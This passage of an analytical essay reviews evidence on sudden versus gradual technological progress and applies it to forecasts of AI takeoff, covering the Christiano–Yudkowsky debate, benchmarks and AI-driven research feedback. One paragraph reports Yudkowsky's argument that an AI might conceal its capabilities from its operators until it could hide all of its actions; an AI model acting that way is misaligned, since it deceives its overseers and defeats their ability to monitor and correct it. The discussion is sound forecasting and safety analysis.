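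Yin and Wang explain the actual pattern with a model in which a solution has many components. An innovator sometimes starts again with new random components, and sometimes keeps replacing one component of the best existing solution until it improves, then moves on to the next. Each success opens up a new component that nobody has improved yet, so records tend to come close together. The long waits occur because a component becomes harder to improve as it gets better. The number of records after *n* attempts grows roughly in proportion to *n* ÷ ln *n*, so increasing the attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 produces about 7.5 times as many records.

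A surge in the number of attempts should therefore produce many more records, provided that people can see and build on the best solution. Yin and Wang tested this condition with a series of programming contests. The early contests showed every solution to everyone, while later ones kept solutions secret for the first two days. Open periods produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed periods of the same length. In closed contests, the record holder kept breaking the record at a nearly constant rate while everyone else's chances fell steadily, so secrecy helped whoever was ahead but reduced what the larger total effort achieved.

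The study counts records without comparing their size with an earlier yearly trend, so a burst of ten tiny improvements counts as ten records and the atomic bomb would count as one.

### Forecasting costs from past trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly pretended to be in the past, used only the data available by then and compared their forecasts with what happened later. Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

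log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + average yearly change + random shock

In a random walk with drift, the drift is the average yearly change in cost, which is negative if the technology gets cheaper. A shock is permanent because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. In the more common way of fitting a trend, the cost is expected to return to the old line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk made better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

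Forecast errors grow with time, both because shocks accumulate and because nobody knows the drift exactly. If the typical shock is K and the forecaster has *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift from, the typical error after *t* years is

K × √(t + t² ÷ m)

With a K of 0.15, or about 15 percent a year, and 20 years of data, a forecast is typically off by about 17 percent after one year and by a factor of about 1.8 after ten. This version treats the shocks as independent, but in the data a shock in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction, which makes the errors larger.

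The method is useful despite such large errors because long-run cost trends differ so much between technologies. The price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years without falling in the long run, while solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. From the record up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at only about 5 percent. They write that trends sometimes break, but that the breaks are "not so large and so common" as to make forecasting useless.

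Park and Magee (2016) reviewed earlier work in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* and concluded that no known study had shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. They suggest that apparent jumps in fast-moving fields may come from missing data between two records. Missing data could explain the apparent jump in the obscure cotton gins, but not the one in nuclear weapons, which had no weaker predecessors for historians to overlook.

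### Why steps are common and large jumps rare

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies compare a step with different things. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every two years on average, but it does this by staying flat for six years and then becoming eight times better overnight. Sood and Tellis would see a long wait and a sharp step. AI Impacts would count the eightfold improvement as six years of progress and, because six years have passed, would calculate the size of the jump as zero.

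The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on the usual pace. If a capability normally grows by 10 percent a year, a 26 percent rise in one year is about 2.4 years of progress, which is enough for M'Hamdi and Jeong to count it but far less than ten years. To make ten years of progress in one year, the capability would have to become about 2.6 times as good. To make a century of progress, it would have to become about 14,000 times as good, and hardly any capability improves that much in a year.

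In slow-moving fields, much smaller surprises can put a technology years ahead of its trend. In Farmer and Lafond's model with a K of 0.15, if a technology gets cheaper by 1 percent a year, chance alone would put it ten years ahead in about one year out of four. Most of these would not be robust jumps, because a trend with that much random variation can't be forecast precisely. A 100-year jump would still require a shock nearly seven times the typical size, which would practically never happen if the shocks follow a normal distribution. When one does happen, it probably has a special cause, such as new physics, a threshold or a patron with unusual ambitions.

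The choice of metric explains some of the remaining difference. Farmer and Lafond studied cost, which depends on many separate parts of a product and matters to nearly every buyer. Most of the large jumps AI Impacts found were in features such as height or size. Only three metrics in its collection account for both cost and performance. None of them jumped, but such data are scarce and AI Impacts could easily have missed a jump. The best example of the difference is nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of weight but not clearly in cost.

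### A surge in wartime production

None of these samples separates the effect of a surge in effort from the technology's own rate of progress. Wright's law is similarly hard to interpret, since rising output may be a result of falling costs as well as a cause. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer addressed this problem by studying American production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered the weapons they needed to fight, mostly regardless of whether prices had fallen. Output also rose abruptly, which made the effect of experience easier to distinguish from the effect of time.

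A study of wartime weapon costs attributed their fall about equally to growing experience and to a trend that would have continued without it. If a weapon's cost fell by half, an equal split implies that it would have fallen by about 29 percent without the extra experience. Wartime research and better management could also have lowered costs steadily over those years, so the trend doesn't necessarily reflect ordinary peacetime progress.

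An invented example shows what such a surge does to a trend. A factory has made 1,000 engines and makes 100 more a year. Each doubling of its total output cuts the cost per engine by 10 percent. At this pace, the cost falls by about 2.9 percent a year, half from experience and half from the passage of time. In wartime the factory starts making 1,000 engines a month. After a year it has made 13,000, and the cost has fallen by a third. In yearly records, this would appear as a jump about 13 years ahead of the trend. In monthly records, the first step would be less than four years ahead, and each later step would be smaller.

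A large enough order can therefore cause a moderate jump without any new invention, but the jump appears only in records too coarse to show the steps. The wartime factories were also making things that engineers already knew how to build, and spending money on that has much more predictable results than spending it on a search for something that may not work.

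## What the record implies for forecasts of AI

Forecasters who draw on this history mostly accept the same cases but disagree about which of them AI resembles. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the world gradually enough for people to see it coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had long expected a far more sudden change. In 2021 he went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

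### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make and almost as useful, so if many people want the invention, somebody will probably make the worse version first. AI a little short of overwhelmingly powerful should already speed up the economy a great deal, so he predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that output now doubles about every 25 years. Even Christiano's "slow" outcome would mean growth of about 19 percent a year instead of 3. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

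Yudkowsky agrees that nearly everything has a forerunner, but thinks the forerunner often doesn't matter, because a machine can contain 95 percent of the necessary technology and have almost none of the effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, their reactor was almost self-sustaining but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

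The fission bomb is the best case for sudden progress, because even a huge effort produced no weaker version first. But the first bombs were no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same energy, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane was no faster than an ocean liner. Both inventions brought sudden progress on one metric, but progress was gradual on others that mattered at least as much to buyers.

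Yudkowsky also cites AlphaFold 2, which, unlike the first AlphaFold, was accurate enough to start replacing experiments. But CASP scores had been rising quickly since 2016. An early system can therefore give good warning to people who measure its performance, even if customers have no use for it. Such a warning wouldn't be enough to confirm Christiano's prediction, because he expects the early systems to change the economy.

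Yudkowsky gives two reasons why advances in AI capability might not have visible effects right away. Regulation can keep a working technology out of use for years. For example, faster vaccine design does little to speed up vaccination when approval takes up most of the time. An AI might also hide what it can do. If it could conceal only 95 percent of its actions from its operators, it would have good reason to wait until it could conceal all of them. Regulatory delay has many precedents, but this record has none for concealment by the technology itself, since technologies such as solar cells have no motive to perform badly in tests.

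Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, but only humans build reactors. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. When nobody is trying to improve something, a large improvement may be easy to make, whereas AI companies are already looking for every change that makes their products more useful. Most of the large jumps in AI Impacts' collection came in features that few people had tried to maximise, which fits Christiano's answer. Yudkowsky replies that the large change was possible whatever evolution was selecting for, and that a company could find it too.

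That reply shows that a jump is possible, but not that it is likely. Christiano has the stronger argument about what usually happens when many people work on a metric, but his claim about a four-year doubling is much more specific, and few of the historical cases are evidence for or against it.

### Whether AI is different

AI Impacts starts from the low frequency of large jumps across all technologies and asks whether anything about AI makes one more likely. On a page last updated in May 2020, it calls the base rate "extremely low", which is harder to defend now that Sempere's list suggests about one technology in ten has had a large jump. AI Impacts reviews about ten arguments for a jump in AI and finds none convincing, but describes the question as open.

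One argument for a sudden jump in AI is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, and that whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things without causing large jumps. The cuprate superconductors are a partial exception, but only a few groups were looking for them, and AI research now has far more people trying far more variations.

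Another argument for a sudden jump is that software can be copied, so the owner of the first human-level AI could soon run a million copies of it. AI Impacts answers that this is true of any program. A new audio player spreads to millions of computers without causing a jump, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. This reply holds only if the previous AI was nearly as good, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. Copying would make a jump much larger, but it can't cause one by itself.

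The argument from uneven skills is harder to dismiss. A car can't replace a human driver until it does everything well enough to be safe, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Similarly, the Atlantic speed record jumped because planes were already much faster than ships by the time they had the range to cross. But AI Impacts points out that people can often use a new technology alongside the old one. Human drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. Programmers and researchers have also adopted AI piecemeal, so AI is less likely to develop a large, unnoticed lead over people in their work than in jobs where it can't be used until it can do the whole job.

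### Smooth in inputs, sudden in time

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect no large jumps in general ability relative to the inputs of computing power, data and research effort, but they do not assume the same relative to calendar time. If AI systems took over much of the research, effort could multiply within months, and general ability could rise sharply in that time while remaining on trend for the amount of work done.

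Shah and colleagues base the historical part of their case on the argument from many parts and on AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare. They also use evidence from AI itself. When training uses ten times as much computing power, average scores on broad sets of tests are fairly predictable, to within about 20 percentage points. Individual abilities are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few examples of a model going from chance to above 90 percent in one step. One was GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems. GPT-3 had used more than ten times as much computing power as the model it was compared with, so testing models between the two might have shown a steadier rise.

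Some sudden gains also come from how a test is scored. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete 0.5 percent of such tasks. At 95 percent it will complete 8 percent, and at 99 percent, 61 percent. Counting correct steps instead would show only a modest improvement. But users usually need the whole task done, as Shah and colleagues concede, so the sudden gain in completed tasks is still real.

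They consider thresholds the most convincing reason to expect a jump. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only when the model is large enough. But they argue that other technologies have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare. That is true of technologies in general, but thresholds played a part in several of the ten largest jumps, and the atomic bomb was a sudden advance despite heavy effort. The rarity of large jumps is therefore reassuring only to someone who already thinks that AI has no important threshold ahead.

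Continuity in inputs is still useful to a laboratory, which can test each model before using ten times as much computing power on the next, and can limit the size of each increase. This continuity is much less useful to a government that doesn't know how much the laboratory is spending.

### The effort behind AI

The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Shah and colleagues compare this with the fastest growth in solar installations (1.5-fold), mobile phones (twofold) and genome sequencing (3.3-fold). The cost of training a leading model grew more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, or about 1,100-fold in total. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling every year, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

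Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. That is more than 2 percent of American economic output, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project in its peak year, though some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services or for buildings abroad. The Manhattan Project grew faster. Its total spending rose 114-fold in three years, while AI training costs, growing 2.4-fold a year, would rise 14-fold in that time. Effort on AI has grown very fast for a decade, rather than beginning as a sudden programme.

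The model of unknown difficulty can be applied to this growth if AGI depends on a single all-or-nothing breakthrough. If cumulative effort rises 2.4-fold a year, Davidson's range for α, from 0.02 to 0.23, gives a 2 to 18 percent chance of success each year. With an α of 0.1, the chance is 8 percent a year, but it would fall below 2 percent by the fifth year if spending levelled off. Training cost is a crude proxy for all the work on AI, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the comparison shows how much a forecast depends on whether spending can keep growing.

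### Three measures of progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions.

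| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's task length | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. This implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. By September 2026, the index was about two years ahead of the old trend, with no single large step. Progress in DNA sequencing also sped up in 2008, but by much more.

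The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Six weeks later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported a score of 62.7 percent for OpenAI's model, more than twice as high.

Even this was not a jump when measured in years of earlier progress. The score had risen by about 30 points in the four months to late July. At that pace, GPT-6 Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken a little over four months, so they came about three months early. A perfect score would have come only eight months early. The series is too short to give a reliable trend, and the test covers too narrow a range of ability to reveal a large jump. Its designers looked for puzzles that defeated AI systems, so scores started near zero, and they can't go above 100.

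Epoch's index avoids much of this problem because it relies on harder tests as models master the easy ones. But a sudden gain in one skill hardly affects the index, so an AI could suddenly get much better at unfamiliar puzzles while the index stayed on its usual trend, without either measurement being wrong.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all models alike, while the one behind the 99.9 percent used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. Comparing the 0.5 percent of March with the 99.9 percent of September would count a change of software as progress in the model. But the 99.9 percent is a real result, and Shah and colleagues had warned about this source of surprise. Studies of smooth progress usually keep the surrounding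 software fixed, but someone outside a laboratory could improve it and suddenly make a model already in use much more capable.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates are closer to four months. At that rate, task length doubles six times in two years, which would have taken three and a half years at the old pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls results above 16 hours unreliable because the test set has too few tasks that long. The series therefore couldn't show whether task length has jumped since the spring of 2026.

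News from the last weeks of 2026 doesn't clearly change what the record implies. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index, but he complains in *AI #197* that Astra took steps backwards in many practical ways. He reports in *AI #192* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon looked like a large leap over its Gemini 4 Argon from two weeks earlier. Argon was not fully at the frontier, though, so part of that leap was Google catching up.

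According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had eight equally likely choices. Perplexity should be less prone to sudden steps than an all-or-nothing test, but it doesn't measure what the model can do, so it could miss the effect of crossing a threshold.

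### When AI does AI research

No earlier technology in this record did much of the research needed to improve itself. Yudkowsky considers this the main reason to distrust historical trends. He sees no reason to expect computer chips to keep improving at the old pace if a discovery made minds a million times faster. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes Davidson's similar view that early systems will help a little, later ones will help more, and the last will do nearly all the work. AI Impacts objects that positive feedback is common but rarely becomes strong enough to dominate. It said in 2020 that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its view.

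Cunningham and eight other economists have now built such a model. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms make better AI. The strength of the whole loop is the product of three quantities:

strength = return to research × added research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

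The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The economists estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. They also estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to Epoch's index. Acceleration sustains itself if the return, the 6.5 points and the proportional increase in research effort from each point multiply to more than 1. Each point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

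Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the much later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the AI of early 2025 had found no clear benefit to programmers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6.

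The 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster programmers don't supply. If salaries are a third of the cost of research, as one estimate of training costs suggests, quadrupling the staff's productivity would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or only 3 percent per point.

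The 15 percent figure is just as uncertain. The next table shows how it changes with different estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

All four gains are among the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. If the highest is correct, the economists' own figure of 9 percent is above the threshold. Such rapid gains may partly reflect faster growth in research effort, which would raise the threshold again. So the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the numbers. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration a very loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and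 rapid acceleration.

In the economists' equations, even feedback below the threshold speeds up progress. If staff and computing power grow steadily, the loop eventually multiplies the resulting rate of progress in algorithms by 1 ÷ (1 − strength). A strength of 0.2 makes progress 1.25 times as fast, 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. A nuclear reactor just short of a chain reaction multiplies neutrons by the same formula, so the physicists in Chicago could tell from their measurements that their reactor was about to start. If AI feedback strengthens gradually, progress should speed up noticeably before the loop can sustain itself. But if one new model raised the strength from 0.6 to above 1, there would be little time to notice.

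The feedback from AI to AI research seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023 and agents writing entire files by 2025. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power used for such work had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show how much researchers use AI, but their research output may not have grown in proportion.

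Gains in AI can be gradual, as they were in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4 percent each. Participants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and AI agents had contributed little. This fits the argument from many parts, and nobody has yet seen AI change the pattern there.

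Bottlenecks could also make an acceleration brief. If AI greatly improves one part of training and leaves another untouched, the untouched part soon limits overall progress. Some parts also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Better algorithms may need larger training runs to show their value. If so, capabilities would stall without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

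They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI can practise on tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as software, mathematics and optimising algorithms, but designing a drug trial or running a company has no such checks. AI might therefore become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work, at least for a while. Yudkowsky could then be right about a sudden change inside the laboratories while economic statistics still showed nothing unusual.

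Forecasters lack a measurement of how much more research people get done with each new model. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring this with a randomised trial, and suggest that companies also publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI agents. They found almost no data on how much companies spend on running AI agents.
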